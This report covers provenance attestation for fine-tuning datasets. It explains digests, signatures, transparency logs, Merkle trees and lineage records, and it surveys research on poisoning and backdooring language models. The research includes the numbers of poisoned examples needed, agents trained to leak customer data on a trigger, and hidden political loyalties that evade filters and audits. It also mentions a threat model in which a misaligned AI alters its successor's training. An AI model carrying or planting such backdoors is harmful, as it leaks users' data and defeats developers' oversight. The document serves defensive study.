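# Provenance attestation for synthetic and third-party fine-tuning data

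## How fine-tuning data are made and where they can be altered

Provenance attestation means attaching signed, checkable records to a dataset so that later users can see where the data came from and what has been done to them since. Software companies already keep such records to show that the program on a download page is the one its developers built. The proposal for AI is to keep them for fine-tuning data, the examples that developers use to adjust an already trained model. Developers often buy these examples from vendors, download them from public hubs or have another model write them. *AI Data Security*, a 2025 guidance sheet from the US National Security Agency and partner agencies, recommends digital signatures, provenance tracking and secure storage for the data that train AI systems.

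A language model first learns to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text, most of it from the web. Fine-tuning then uses far fewer examples to teach the model how to behave, for example to follow instructions, write code in a certain style or refuse some requests. In supervised fine-tuning, each example pairs a prompt with a good answer, and training makes the model more likely to give that answer. In preference fine-tuning, each example has a prompt and two answers, one marked as better, and training pushes the model towards the better answer and away from the other. Developers often run the two in sequence. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, took their supervised examples from the preferred answers in their preference pairs, so a single altered pair would have reached the model in both stages.

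An attacker poisons training data by adding, changing or removing examples to make the model behave as the attacker wants. One possible result is a backdoor, a behaviour that stays hidden until a trigger, such as an odd phrase, appears in the prompt.

### The route from origin to training run

The Allen Institute for AI publishes almost every step in making its fine-tuning data. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on its family of open models, describes a fine-tuning set of about 2.27 million examples. The team collected prompts from at least ten outside datasets and took most of the answers from two outside models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. For many programming prompts, QwQ-32B wrote up to 16 answers each, and the team kept those that passed test cases from another model, GPT-4.1. The team then filtered out examples with unclear licences, unfinished reasoning or heavy repetition, as well as those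 with visible traces of the models that wrote them, such as mentions of other AI developers or Chinese political values. To choose the mix of data, the team trained trial models on a base of 100,000 examples plus up to 100,000 from one category at a time. Last, it removed examples that overlapped with the benchmark questions.

Commercial developers give less detail, but the ingredients look similar. The *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) lists 67 sources for one fine-tuning mix and 79 for another. Some are open, some licensed, and some synthetic, meaning that a model wrote the examples wholly or in part. The *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (2026), on a small model for phones and similar devices, reports about 3.16 million examples, mostly from open datasets, with 116,600 synthetic ones to fill gaps. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) treats synthetic data, once a niche technique,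 as a core part of the process.

Such counts can understate how much of the data came from other models. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes training on a public dataset that NVIDIA had generated with Qwen3 and DeepSeek models. Both are therefore generator models for EngGPT2, although its developers got the models' output second-hand, along with the licence terms of each.

The largest companies also buy human work. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reported on contractors who rate and critique ChatGPT's answers, some of whom work through the vendor Mercor. According to an internal document, projects of this kind can have more than ten thousand contractors.

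Between these stages the data sit in files on a vendor's server, on a public hub such as Hugging Face, or in the developer's cloud storage. Eventually a training job reads one of those files.

### Five points of tampering in a set of 50,000 examples

Suppose a developer assembles 50,000 examples to improve a coding assistant. A vendor's annotators supply 30,000 and a generator model writes the other 20,000. The developer filters both sets, mixes what is left into one file, and stores it for some weeks before training. Banerjee and colleagues estimated that preference data cost $1.30 per human-labelled example and one to two cents per synthetic one. At those prices, the vendor's examples would cost $39,000 and the model's between $200 and $400.

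An attacker can reach these data at five points.

| Point of tampering | One alteration | Who could make it |
|---|---|---|
| At the source | An annotator marks the less secure of two programs as the better one, several hundred times | Vendor employee or contractor; dishonest supplier; for public data, any outsider who can contribute |
| In the generator model | Someone swaps the model for a copy that slips weak password checks into its code | Whoever publishes the model; an insider who runs it |
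| Inside a processing step | A changed line in the filter lets through every example with a chosen phrase in it | Insider; outsider using an engineer's compromised account |
| In storage or transit | An intruder rewrites 200 examples in the mixed file after filtering | Outsider with a compromised account; staff of the hub or cloud provider |
| By substitution when training starts | The training job opens a different file from the one the developer approved | Insider with control of the job |

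Tampering at the source needs the least skill. A contractor who had worked for several AI companies told Cox of sometimes choosing the worst answers on purpose to sabotage the training, but doubted that it made much difference when hundreds of other people were also rating. Other contractors had lost their jobs for submitting AI-written work as their own, which Mercor's contracts forbid. A whole company could misrepresent the origin of its data just as easily. A supplier that sold the developer 30,000 model-written examples at the price of human-written ones would spend roughly $300 to $600 and collect $39,000. The buyer could not rely on software to detect the fraud. According to one of the documents Cox obtained, reviewers should avoid AI detectors because they are unreliable, and look instead for signs such as repetitive wording or work that comes back too fast.

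The generator model is also a supplier, though developers seldom treat it as one. If they download it from a hub, they may get the wrong model. *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025) describes attackers who upload models under names that resemble those of well-known organisations. If developers use a model on another company's servers, they cannot see which version they are using, and the company may change it halfway through the job. Banerjee and colleagues used only downloadable models partly to rule that out. A compromised generator is also hard to detect from its output, since a model can sometimes pass on a trait through text with no visible connection to that trait. For that reason, *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report on secret modifications of AI systems, recommends that developers record which model wrote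 each synthetic example.

Processing steps look routine, so an attacker can hide tampering in them. Banerjee and Aarne describe how an attacker could replace a filter with a worse one or interfere with its development so that it never works well. They suggest occasionally planting known-bad examples to check that the filter still catches them. A filter can also do damage by removing good examples. If it drops every example in which the assistant warns about insecure code, the final file contains nothing bad, and only a comparison with the input would show the loss. That comparison is often awkward to make. Bhattacharjee, Sharma and colleagues (2026) observe in *CuratorKIT* that developers tend to use separate tools for collecting, deduplicating, generating and filtering data, which makes it difficult to work out later why an example was kept or removed. Their tool keeps an append-only history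 for each example.

Data can also be altered in storage. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a leading public hub for models and datasets, disclosed that an intruder had used a malicious dataset to get into its internal systems. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) the company reported unauthorised access to some internal datasets but "no evidence of tampering" with public ones. That may well be right, but a developer who had downloaded a dataset that week could not verify it unless somebody had recorded beforehand what the dataset was supposed to contain. An attacker may not need to break in. Meiklejohn and colleagues cite researchers who found 1,681 leaked access tokens for Hugging Face accounts, any of which might have let a stranger upload files under the owner's name.

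Even if the vendor, generator, filter and storage are all in order, someone can substitute different data when the training job starts. In at least one public case, an insider interfered with a training process, though not necessarily with its data. Meiklejohn and colleagues cite reports that ByteDance, TikTok's owner, fired an intern for it in 2024. Ruling out a substitution requires evidence from the training run itself. That evidence might come from a trusted execution environment, which is hardware that isolates a computation and signs a statement of which code ran in it.

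There is some disagreement about how many people could alter the data in these ways. Banerjee and Aarne argue that poisoning fine-tuning data usually takes inside access because most of the data come from private sources, though they allow for exceptions such as users who manipulate thumbs-up ratings. Their argument fits companies that keep their data private much better than it fits developers like the Allen Institute, which build on public datasets. Even at the closed companies, the people with inside access include thousands of vendor workers. Banerjee and Aarne consider states the likeliest attackers, followed by employees and terrorist groups, and they also include a misaligned AI system that works inside the company and alters its successor's training. They leave out criminals seeking money because backdoors make little money. That seems fair, but passing off cheap data as expensive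 data is very profitable, and a provenance scheme has to deal with both this fraud and backdoors.

### Digests, signatures, attestations and logs

Four tools from ordinary computer security do most of the work.

A digest is a short fingerprint that a hash function computes from a file. With SHA-256, a common choice, the word "hello" gives a 64-character string that begins 2cf24dba, and "Hello" gives one that begins 185f8db3. The same input always gives the same digest, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different files that share one. So the developer can record the digest of the 30,000-example file on delivery and compute it again before training to check whether even one character has changed. A different digest does not show which character changed or whether the change was malicious. Saving the file again with different line endings also changes the digest.

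A digest alone does little against an intruder who can change both the file and the note containing the digest, because the intruder can compute a new digest and replace the old one. A digital signature lets the developer detect such a change. The vendor keeps a secret number, called a private key, and publishes a matching public key. It computes the signature from the private key and the digest. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the digest, and nobody without the private key can make a signature that passes. If an intruder rewrites 200 examples on the way to the developer, the vendor's signature no longer matches the file.

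An attestation is a signed statement about a file or a process. For example, the vendor might sign the statement "The file with this digest holds 30,000 examples, which human annotators wrote between March and May." The signature makes it hard for the vendor to deny having made the claim, but it doesn't make the claim true.

The remaining weakness is the signer. Someone might steal the vendor's key, or the vendor might sign two versions and show each customer a different one. A transparency log defends against both. It is a public record that anyone can add to, but nobody can remove or alter an entry unnoticed. Meiklejohn and colleagues explain that the model is the log of website certificates that followed the 2011 hack of DigiNotar, a certificate issuer. Suppose the vendor logs its signature in June, and in September a thief signs a poisoned version with the stolen key. If developers accept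 only files with a logged signature, the thief has to log the new signature too, and the vendor can find the entry it never made if it checks the log.

The vendor's signature also stops being useful once the developer filters and mixes the data, because the resulting file has a digest that the vendor never saw. A lineage record connects this file to the vendor's original. It is a machine-readable account of a dataset's sources and of each step that changed it, with an attestation for every step. The record can carry a Merkle root, a single digest that commits to all 50,000 examples, instead of a separate digest for each one. An admission gate then checks the record automatically and refuses or quarantines data that do not meet the developer's policy. A bill of materials is a simpler document, a structured list of a product's components.

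### Detectable tampering and harmful data

For provenance purposes, tampering is detectable when someone other than the attacker can notice a mismatch between the data somebody promised and the data the training run used. The promise must be recorded before the tampering, somewhere the attacker cannot rewrite it. Somebody must also compare the two, but Dave Banerjee, in an essay on the same subject as his report with Aarne, suspects that AI developers may be moving too fast to carry out even the easy checks on their own models.

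The 200 examples rewritten in storage are the easiest case to detect, because the file's digest no longer matches the signed one. Model-written text sold at the price of human writing is harder to detect. The vendor's claim is false, but the bytes are exactly those it signed, so the evidence has to come from elsewhere, perhaps from records of how long each annotator took. In the case of the annotator who prefers insecure code, there may be no false claim to detect, because the vendor promised human judgements and delivered them signed, logged and unaltered.

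That last file is authentic and harmful. Data are authentic if they are the ones that the named party vouched for, unchanged. They are harmless if training on them does not make the model behave badly, which a signature cannot show. A file can also be harmless but fail the check, for example if an engineer corrects some spelling mistakes and forgets to record the change. People who build these systems for software make the same distinction. Meiklejohn and colleagues point out that certificate logs do not guarantee that a certificate is "good", only that its owner can find out about a false one. The maintainers of SLSA, an industry standard for securing software supply chains, leave developer trust and code quality out of its scope and warn that SLSA alone cannot establish that software is safe.

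Authenticity can still help a developer look for harm. Banerjee points out that a developer who was certain which data trained a model could run all of them through the finished model and watch for misbehaviour, which might expose a backdoor and its trigger. This works only if the replayed data are the actual training data. It would also take a lot of computing, and the developer may need to know roughly what kind of misbehaviour to look for.

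## What altered data do to a model and what inspection catches

Experiments since 2025 suggest that adding clean data protects a model from poisoning much less than many researchers had assumed, at least when the altered examples all teach the same thing. Until recently, these researchers measured the poison as a share of the training data, so they assumed that an attacker who needed 0.1% of a dataset would need ten times as many altered examples if the dataset were ten times as large. The contractor who chose bad answers on purpose similarly expected other people's work to outweigh those answers.

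### How many altered examples it takes

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether more clean text dilutes the effect of altered documents during pretraining, the stage before fine-tuning. They trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and added 100, 250 or 500 documents meant to make the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. A hundred documents were too few, but with 250 the backdoor worked at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training text.

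The team then found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. How often the backdoor worked depended mainly on the number of altered examples, and raising the number of clean ones from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. The same was true of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service. Without the trigger, the Llama models still refused harmful requests and did about as well on standard tests as models fine-tuned on clean data. So if a set of 50,000 examples contains enough altered ones to create a backdoor, adding another 50,000 clean examples would do little to prevent it.

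Banerjee and Aarne take the pretraining result to suggest that a small number of samples can poison a language model of any size, which goes further than the experiment did. As *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out, the backdoor only produced gibberish, and the largest model tested was much smaller than today's leading ones. The experiment doesn't show that 250 documents could teach a leading model to steal data.

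More complicated behaviour seems to need more examples. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, planted two behaviours in the same 7-billion-parameter model. The first, a fixed reply to a fixed phrase, worked every time after about 900 examples. The second was a secret loyalty, a hidden tendency to advance one politician's interests. It took a training file of about 60,000 conversations and still appeared in only about 70% of the test conversations designed to trigger it.

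Souly and colleagues also left open whether a backdoor from pretraining survives later training. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They pretrained models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on text of which 0.1% was altered, then used clean data to turn the models into agents that carry out tasks by typing commands on a computer. When the trigger appeared in a user's request, the largest model issued a command to run the attacker's program in at least one of 32 attempts for 92.7% of the test prompts. Counting a single success in 32 attempts favors the attacker, but is perhaps fair for a product with many users.

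That attack needed far more than 250 documents, since 0.1% of the text was about half a million documents. The team also tried 2,500 documents with a different trigger, which the attacker has to plant where the agent will read it. The agent then issued the command on 1.4% of prompts, compared with 20% for the same trigger at the full dose. Each figure comes from a single training run.

In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) examined whether an outsider could get text into training data by commenting on web pages. They simulated the comments to avoid harming real sites, and estimated that about 0.13% of web documents could carry an attacker's comment through crawling and filtering into a training set. At that rate, an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to place 250 documents, which the team considers feasible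 with automated tools.

But fine-tuning on clean data weakened the effect on their models. The planted text favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. At the highest dose, it shifted the preferences of a model with 1.3 billion parameters by 19 percentage points, but only 2.6 points remained after the clean fine-tuning. The smallest model kept more of the bias, with its shift falling from 18.6 points to 7.4.

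The larger models in this experiment lost more of the poisoned behaviour, whereas in Hu and colleagues' experiment the largest model had the strongest backdoor. This difference may arise because clean fine-tuning data contain many ordinary questions, which can correct a general bias, but no triggers. Most other evidence on size suggests that larger models are easier to poison. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports that when fine-tuning trained only a small add-on to the model, a model of 7 billion parameters needed fewer altered examples than one of 1.5 billion. Banerjee and Aarne cite a comparison of 24 models in which the larger ones learned malicious behaviour faster.

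### Poisoned records of agents at work

*Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) tested a situation closer to that of a developer who buys fine-tuning data. The team fine-tuned models on traces, the step-by-step records of an agent at work. In one experiment, the agent served customers of an online shop, and the training set held about 4,000 examples. In the altered examples, a trigger appeared and the agent sent the customer's details to an outside server. The team then gave the fine-tuned agent 115 new tasks that contained the trigger, and repeated the test three times.

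| Altered examples | Share of the training set | Tasks in which the agent leaked data |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1% | 0% |
| 80 | 2% | 1% |
| 100 | 2.5% | 97% |
| 200 | 5% | 99.7% |

These figures are for a model with 7 billion parameters. Models with 14 and 32 billion were no more resistant to 200 altered examples, while one with 3 billion leaked data in 47% of tasks. A web-browsing agent trained on 45,000 examples leaked nothing with fewer than 225 altered examples, but leaked data in 99% of tasks with 454.

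The jump between 80 and 100 examples is sharp, but the exact threshold probably shouldn't carry much weight. *Down the rabbit hole of back doors in the AI supply chain*, an article for general readers by Boisvert, Puri and Drouin, gives a leak rate of over 80% with only 2% of the traces altered. If there is a threshold in this region, an imperfect filter can be very useful or useless, depending on the number of altered examples. A filter that removes half of them would stop an attack that uses 150 and do almost nothing against one that uses 400.

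Boisvert and colleagues' most awkward result for provenance involved no dishonest supplier. Developers often have a strong "teacher" agent carry out tasks and then fine-tune a cheaper model on its traces. The researchers assumed that the attacker controlled only a tool or web page that the teacher came across. Instructions planted there made the teacher leak data, and the traces of those leaks went into the training set. The shop agent trained on them leaked data in every task when it encountered the same instructions, and the web agent did so in 92% of tasks. Without the poisoned training, the agents followed the instructions in 17% and 41% of tasks, respectively. The developer could truthfully sign every trace, because the teacher did take those steps. Only a record of the tools and pages the teacher used would lead back to the attacker.

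Clean training afterwards did little to stop the leaks. The team took models trained on data that was a quarter to half poisoned and fine-tuned them on thousands of clean examples. The shop agents still leaked data in over 90% of triggered tasks, and the web agents in all of them. The team also gave a more lightly poisoned shop agent further training with a reward for each completed task. Its task completion rate rose from 35% to 45%, but its leak rate stayed above 99%. The trigger never came up in this training, so the agent never lost a reward for leaking.

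The poisoned agents did about as well at completing tasks as agents trained on clean data, so a developer who checked only task completion would have had no reason to suspect them. They also did better than the original models, which Boisvert and colleagues call a perverse incentive to pick the compromised version. But the improvement came from the fine-tuning, and clean traces would have produced it too.

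### What reading the data catches

Since testing the agent's ability reveals so little, developers might screen the data before training. Boisvert and colleagues tried this with four guardrail models, which are trained to flag unsafe content. The guardrails caught between 0% and 8% of the directly altered traces. The one that caught the most also flagged 52% of the harmless shop traces, apparently because they contained the addresses and credit card numbers that are normal in a shop's records.

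One guardrail, AprielGuard, did much better on the web traces from the manipulated teacher, catching 69% of them with no false alarms. Boisvert and colleagues calculate that this would still have left 372 poisoned traces in the training set, more than the 225 that had been enough to start the leaks. They blame the poor results on missing context. Agents often send data to a server as part of their job, and whether that is malicious depends on what the user asked for.

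Lamerton and Roger got more encouraging results with a general-purpose model as the monitor. Their altered conversations encouraged users with extreme views to take harmful action that would benefit the politician. They diluted these with ordinary conversations until the altered ones made up 12.5%, 6.25% or 3.125% of the data, while keeping the amount of altered data in each training run about the same. The loyalty survived at all three levels, appearing in 62%, 65% and 56% of the relevant test conversations. This fits the finding that the number of altered examples matters more than their share of the data.

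The researchers drew 100 random conversations from each mixture and had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, rate how concerning each was from 1 to 5. Of the conversations with the top rating, 5 of 7 were altered in the first mixture, 3 of 5 in the second and 1 of 3 in the third. The monitor's precision (the share of its alarms that were correct) therefore fell from 71% to 60% to 33%.

The monitor raised two false alarms in every sample. Its precision fell as the share of altered conversations decreased because there were fewer of them to find. Even in the most diluted mixture, a flagged conversation was about ten times as likely to be altered as one picked at random.

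Lamerton and Roger call dataset monitoring a primary line of defence, which is a strong conclusion to draw from 15 flagged conversations. Only three were in the last group, so the true precision could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 79%. The altered conversations were also unusually easy to recognise. A monitor would probably notice encouragement to commit violence sooner than a slightly weak password check among thousands of ordinary programs. Lamerton and Roger warn that a more sophisticated attacker might evade monitoring. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reports such a case. Every filter in its main comparison caught less than 6% of the altered samples, and the paper recommends combining provenance with audits of the whole dataset and of the finished model.

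Lamerton and Roger's monitor gave its top rating to roughly 40% of the altered conversations and 2% of the ordinary ones. If an intruder had rewritten 200 of the developer's 50,000 examples, a monitor with those rates would flag about 80 altered examples and 1,000 harmless ones. Reviewers could read all of the flagged examples, but about 120 altered ones would remain in the file. Only 100 were enough to corrupt the shop agent, although the threshold would differ for a coding assistant.

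### What testing the finished model catches

A developer could also look for the backdoor in the model itself. In a black-box audit, the auditor can prompt the model but cannot look inside it. Lamerton and Roger tried five ways to get their models to reveal the loyalty, from asking directly to starting an answer for the model to finish. When the auditor did not know which politician the model favoured, all five techniques failed every time, even if the auditor knew what kind of situation triggered the loyalty. When the auditor knew the politician, the best technique worked in 17% of attempts. On the models with diluted poison, the rate was about 3%.

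Petri, a tool that uses a model to automate audits, did little better. When the auditors weren't given the politician's name, its scores barely separated the altered models from untouched ones. When they were given full details of the loyalty, they found it in 40% to 50% of audits of the three main models, but one untouched model also gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of its audits. The loyalty was hard to detect partly because it often failed to appear in conversations unlike those in the training data.

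Looking inside the model may work better, but the method Boisvert and colleagues tried, Watch the Weights, did not reliably separate malicious tasks from harmless ones. It compares the model before and after fine-tuning and flags tasks that activate the changes in unusual ways. It flagged every malicious task, but also 97% of the harmless shop and airline tasks and all the harmless web tasks. The team attributes the false alarms to the data it used to define normal activity. Better data might fix this, but a developer would need to know in advance what normal use will look like.

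The auditors' main handicap was that they didn't know what to look for. Banerjee's idea of replaying the training data through the finished model is attractive because those data often contain the trigger or something close to it.

### Demonstrations and real incidents

In all these experiments, researchers poisoned their own models. *Trained to betray*, by Microsoft security researchers Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (November 2026), describes how poisoned datasets and checkpoints (saved copies of a model) can lead coding agents to run an attacker's code.

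Incidents outside the laboratory are harder to verify. The best-known claim concerns DeepSeek R1, an open model from China. According to Banerjee and Aarne, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed malicious text in public code repositories in 2025, DeepSeek trained on it, and users could then get past the model's safety training. They describe this as a successful backdoor and as evidence that such attacks are already happening "in the wild". Their source is *Poison in the Pipeline* (Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator, 2025), which the attacker co-wrote. A firm test would require either R1's training data, to check whether they included the text, or a version of R1 trained without it.

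That test would be useful because a model that was trained on planted text can look the same from the outside as one that found the text through search. In both cases, a short prompt unlocks behaviour that the developer tried to prevent. The Stack's *AI agent whisperer liberates LLM to spout filthy Cardy B lyrics* covers a similar claim by Pliny about Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-Max. Pliny had again put text on the web months earlier, but said that this time the model picked it up through its search tool while answering, without having to be trained on it. A perfect record of the training data would help only when the text came in through training.

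Neither case involves a fine-tuning dataset that a developer bought from a vendor or downloaded from a hub. The contractor's confession comes closer, since those bad ratings may well have gone into training, but there is no evidence of how they affected any model. The shortage of confirmed incidents is only weak reassurance, because the experiments show that a backdoored model can pass its usual tests, and a developer with a poisoned dataset might never find out.

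### Why neither check replaces the other

A developer inspects data to find harmful examples and checks provenance to find inauthentic ones. A reviewer who reads 100 of the 50,000 examples at random has only about a one in three chance of seeing at least one of the 200 rewritten ones, and still has to recognise it as altered. A digest check would catch the change even if the new examples looked innocent.

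Poisoned traces signed by a dishonest vendor would pass the same check. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, also treats provenance records as an aid to transparency, not as proof of safe behaviour. Even an honest signature would not help with the traces from the manipulated teacher. Somebody has to inspect their content, or at least the environments where the teacher produced them.

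Hu and colleagues doubt that any check on the data will be enough. They want developers to treat the origin of pretraining data as part of an agent's security, but consider it more practical to screen the agent's commands before they run. Screening makes sense for an attack that ends in a recognisable command. It would be less useful against a coding assistant that writes subtly insecure programs, because there may be no single action to block.

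The two checks on data also make each other more useful. Graf and colleagues suggest that filters should treat text from pages with open comment forms as riskier, which requires the developer to know where each piece of text came from. Provenance also matters after an inspection finds something. Suppose a dishonest supplier has altered 150 traces and a monitor flags one of them. Without a lineage record, the developer can delete only that trace, and the remaining 149 are still enough to corrupt an agent like the one in the shop experiment. With a lineage record, the developer can identify the supplier and quarantine everything else from the same source.

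## Lineage records: what they must contain and how they are checked

A spreadsheet of names and dates is enough to trace a bad batch to its supplier. Exposing tampering takes more, because an attacker can edit the spreadsheet too, and names and dates can't be checked against the data itself. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a review of research on running AI systems, describes a shift from logs that people can rewrite towards content-addressed records, which identify each file by a digest of its contents instead of a name like "final_v3".

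### The fields and the attacks they expose

The developer described earlier has 30,000 examples from a vendor and 20,000 from a generator model. Each time data arrive or change, the software that handles them should write a new record with at least these fields.

| Field | Tampering it can expose |
|---|---|
| Source and supplier | Someone uploads a copy under a name that resembles the real supplier's |
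| Version | A hub quietly replaces the dataset, or someone brings back an old version that the vendor withdrew |
| Digest and number of examples | An intruder rewrites 200 examples in storage, or the training job opens a different file |
| Each transformation, with the version of its code and its settings | An insider changes a line in the filter |
| Examples added and dropped at each step | Someone slips in extra examples during mixing, or a filter removes every warning about insecure code |
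| Who approved the step | An attacker uses an engineer's account, and the engineer finds an approval they never gave |
| Digest of the parent record | Someone inserts a file with no history, or cuts a step out of the history |

Synthetic examples also need fields for the model that wrote them.

Comparing the counts is the easiest check. If the filter takes in 50,000 examples, drops 4,400 and leaves 45,600, a mixed file with 45,700 contains 100 unexplained examples. But this check will not detect an intruder who replaces examples one for one, and it may not detect a filter that drops the wrong examples in the usual quantity. The record should therefore list which examples each step dropped and why, and the developer should keep the dropped examples for a while.

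The code version lets a colleague check the record by running the approved filter on the parent file and comparing the results. This works for a filter with fixed rules, but one that uses a language model to judge examples may give different results when rerun, so the developer also has to save the original verdicts.

The source field is weaker, since a vendor that passes off model-written text as human work will enter "human annotators". A more detailed record makes the lie harder to keep up and the damage easier to limit. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* describes LIFEDATA, a system that tracks versions of a dataset together with its annotations and information about the annotators. A developer who caught one contractor preferring insecure programs could use such records to find that contractor's other ratings.

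### A Merkle root for eight examples and for 50,000

If someone rewrites 200 examples, a digest of the whole file can show that the file has changed, but not which examples were rewritten. A Merkle tree can show both.

```
                   root
             /              \
        H1234                H5678
       /     \              /     \
    H12       H34        H56       H78
    / \       / \        / \       / \
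  H1   H2   H3   H4    H5   H6   H7   H8
```

The developer hashes each example with SHA-256, which gives the eight digests in the bottom row. It then joins H1 and H2 end to end and hashes the result to get H12, and does the same with the other three pairs. Hashing H12 together with H34 gives H1234, hashing H56 with H78 gives H5678, and hashing those two results together gives the root. That makes 15 hashes. The developer publishes only the 32-byte root.

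Now suppose the vendor wants proof that example 3 was in the set, and the developer doesn't want to reveal the other seven. The developer sends example 3, its position, and three digests: H4, H12 and H5678. The vendor hashes the example to get H3, combines it with H4 to get H34, combines H12 with that to get H1234, and combines that with H5678. If the result equals the published root, example 3 was in the set. To pass off a different example, the developer would need two inputs with the same digest.

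Each doubling of the dataset adds one level to the tree and one digest to the proof. Fifteen levels can hold 32,768 examples and sixteen can hold 65,536, so a dataset of 50,000 needs sixteen levels, and its proof is 16 digests of 32 bytes each, or 512 bytes. The computation is also fast enough to be practical. Meiklejohn and colleagues took 96 seconds to build a more elaborate tree with 100 million entries, and tens of microseconds to produce or check a proof.

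If an intruder rewrites example 3, H3, H34, H1234 and the root all change, while the other 11 digests stay the same. A developer who kept the old tree can find the change by comparing the two trees from the top down. H5678 still matches, so the altered example is in the left half. H12 also matches, so the example is under H34, where only H3 is different. In the set of 50,000, the same search takes sixteen steps.

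Adding or dropping an example also changes the root, but dropped examples are awkward to trace. If someone deletes example 3 and closes the gap, examples 4 to 8 each move up one place, and H12 is the only pair hash that stays the same. The tree looks almost entirely new, although seven examples are unchanged. Developers can avoid this by leaving an agreed marker in the empty place or by comparing the bottom rows of the two trees as lists.

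The tree also needs a rule for handling an odd number of digests. Some trees pair the leftover digest with itself. Seven examples then have the same root as eight in which the seventh appears twice, so an attacker could repeat that example without changing the root. Storing the number of examples alongside the root lets a checker detect the repetition.

### What goes into each digest

The tree protects only what the developer hashes in the bottom row. In *Poisoned Acoustics*, Dahme (2025) trained a small classifier on about 9,600 traffic recordings after relabelling 48 recordings of trucks as cars. The classifier then mistook 95.7% of trucks for cars. Its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%, because trucks made up only about 3% of the data. The attack didn't change the audio, so digests of the audio files would all have matched. Dahme also lists digests of the spectrograms (pictures of the sound)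 as a control that catches the relabelling, but this seems unlikely to work, since the attack didn't change those either.

Dahme's proposed tree does catch it, because each digest in the bottom row covers the recording's identifier, label and files together. For preference data, the digest must cover the mark that shows which answer is better. If it covers only the text, someone could swap the marks on several hundred pairs without changing the root.

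Plain digests can also leak information. The proof for example 3 includes H4, so the vendor could test guesses about example 4 by hashing them. Meiklejohn and colleagues prevent this by hashing each example together with a secret random number. They also put each example at a position that only the developer can compute but anyone can verify, so the developer can prove that an example is absent by showing that its position is empty. After a vendor recalls a poisoned batch, a developer could use such proofs to reassure customers. Each proof covers only the exact example, though, and a copy with one extra comma would have a different position.

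*Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) proposes a similar tree for a market in training data, but guarantees only the integrity of the records. The tree does not prove that the training or pricing was done correctly.

### Recording legitimate edits

If an engineer corrects the spelling in 40 prompts, the root changes, just as it would after an attack. To distinguish the correction from an attack, the engineer keeps the old version and its record unchanged and creates a new version with its own record. The new record contains the new root, the digest of the old record, the version of the correction script, the identifiers of the 40 prompts and the name of whoever approved the change. Anyone who checks the new file can follow the chain of records back to the vendor's delivery. If an intruder rewrites a stored file, the resulting root does not appear in any record.

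An insider could write a well-formed record that describes 200 poisoned examples as spelling corrections. The record still helps, because a reviewer can compare the two trees and then needs to read only the 200 changes, before and after, instead of 50,000 examples.

Some edits, such as changes to line endings, are too trivial to record. The developer can avoid false alarms from these by converting every example to a standard form before hashing it. The training job must read the same form. If the hashing step ignores extra spaces and the training job doesn't, an attacker can use a pattern of spaces as a trigger without changing the root.

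### Datasets published as lists of web addresses

The trade-off between catching attacks and tolerating harmless changes is much worse when the publisher doesn't control the files. Large image datasets often consist of web addresses with captions, because storing and sharing the images would be expensive or legally risky. Each user downloads the images from the original sites, perhaps years after the publisher last looked at the images.

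*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) reports that some of the websites hosting dataset images no longer had owners. When a domain name expires, anyone can buy it and put new images at the old addresses. The paper estimates that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of the roughly 400 million images it lists. In a trial on a private copy, the researchers replaced only 1,000 images and left the captions unchanged, and the trained model misclassified the targeted image 60% of the time.

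The researchers also bought several expired domains from each of ten datasets. Their servers returned an error to every visitor and logged the requests. They counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They also looked for earlier attempts and found one suspicious domain, whose new owner was showing advertisements.

Digests would have stopped the attack. If the publisher hashes each image when adding it to the list, the user's software can discard any image that no longer matches. Only two of the ten datasets came with image digests, and most of the popular download scripts for those two ignored them. Some of the LAION lists included hashes of the address and caption but not of the image, so a swapped image would have passed. After Carlini and colleagues contacted the publishers, six more datasets added image digests. The team also added an optional check to img2dataset,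 the most widely used downloader.

A strict digest check would have discarded 62% of the surviving images in Conceptual Captions, a 2018 dataset of 3.3 million images, although nobody had found an attack of the kind the check guards against. Carlini and colleagues had an original copy of the dataset. By 2023, 2.9 million of the images were still online, but only 1.1 million had the same digest. The other 1.8 million had changed, probably in most cases because a site had resized or re-encoded them. A perceptual hash, which changes little when an image is resized, would keep more of them, but the team rejected that option because an attacker can craft a poisoned image with the same perceptual hash as the original.

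A digest doesn't help if an attacker alters the data before the publisher computes it, because the digest will match the altered data. Many text datasets use Wikipedia's regular snapshots. Carlini and colleagues found that these snapshots copied articles in a predictable order, so they could predict when a given article would be copied, usually to within about half an hour. An attacker could insert a malicious edit just before then, and it would stay in the snapshot even if an editor removed it from the live site minutes later. They estimated that this could work for 6.5% of English articles. To prevent it, they suggest copying articles in random order, or holding the snapshot back while trusted editors correct it.

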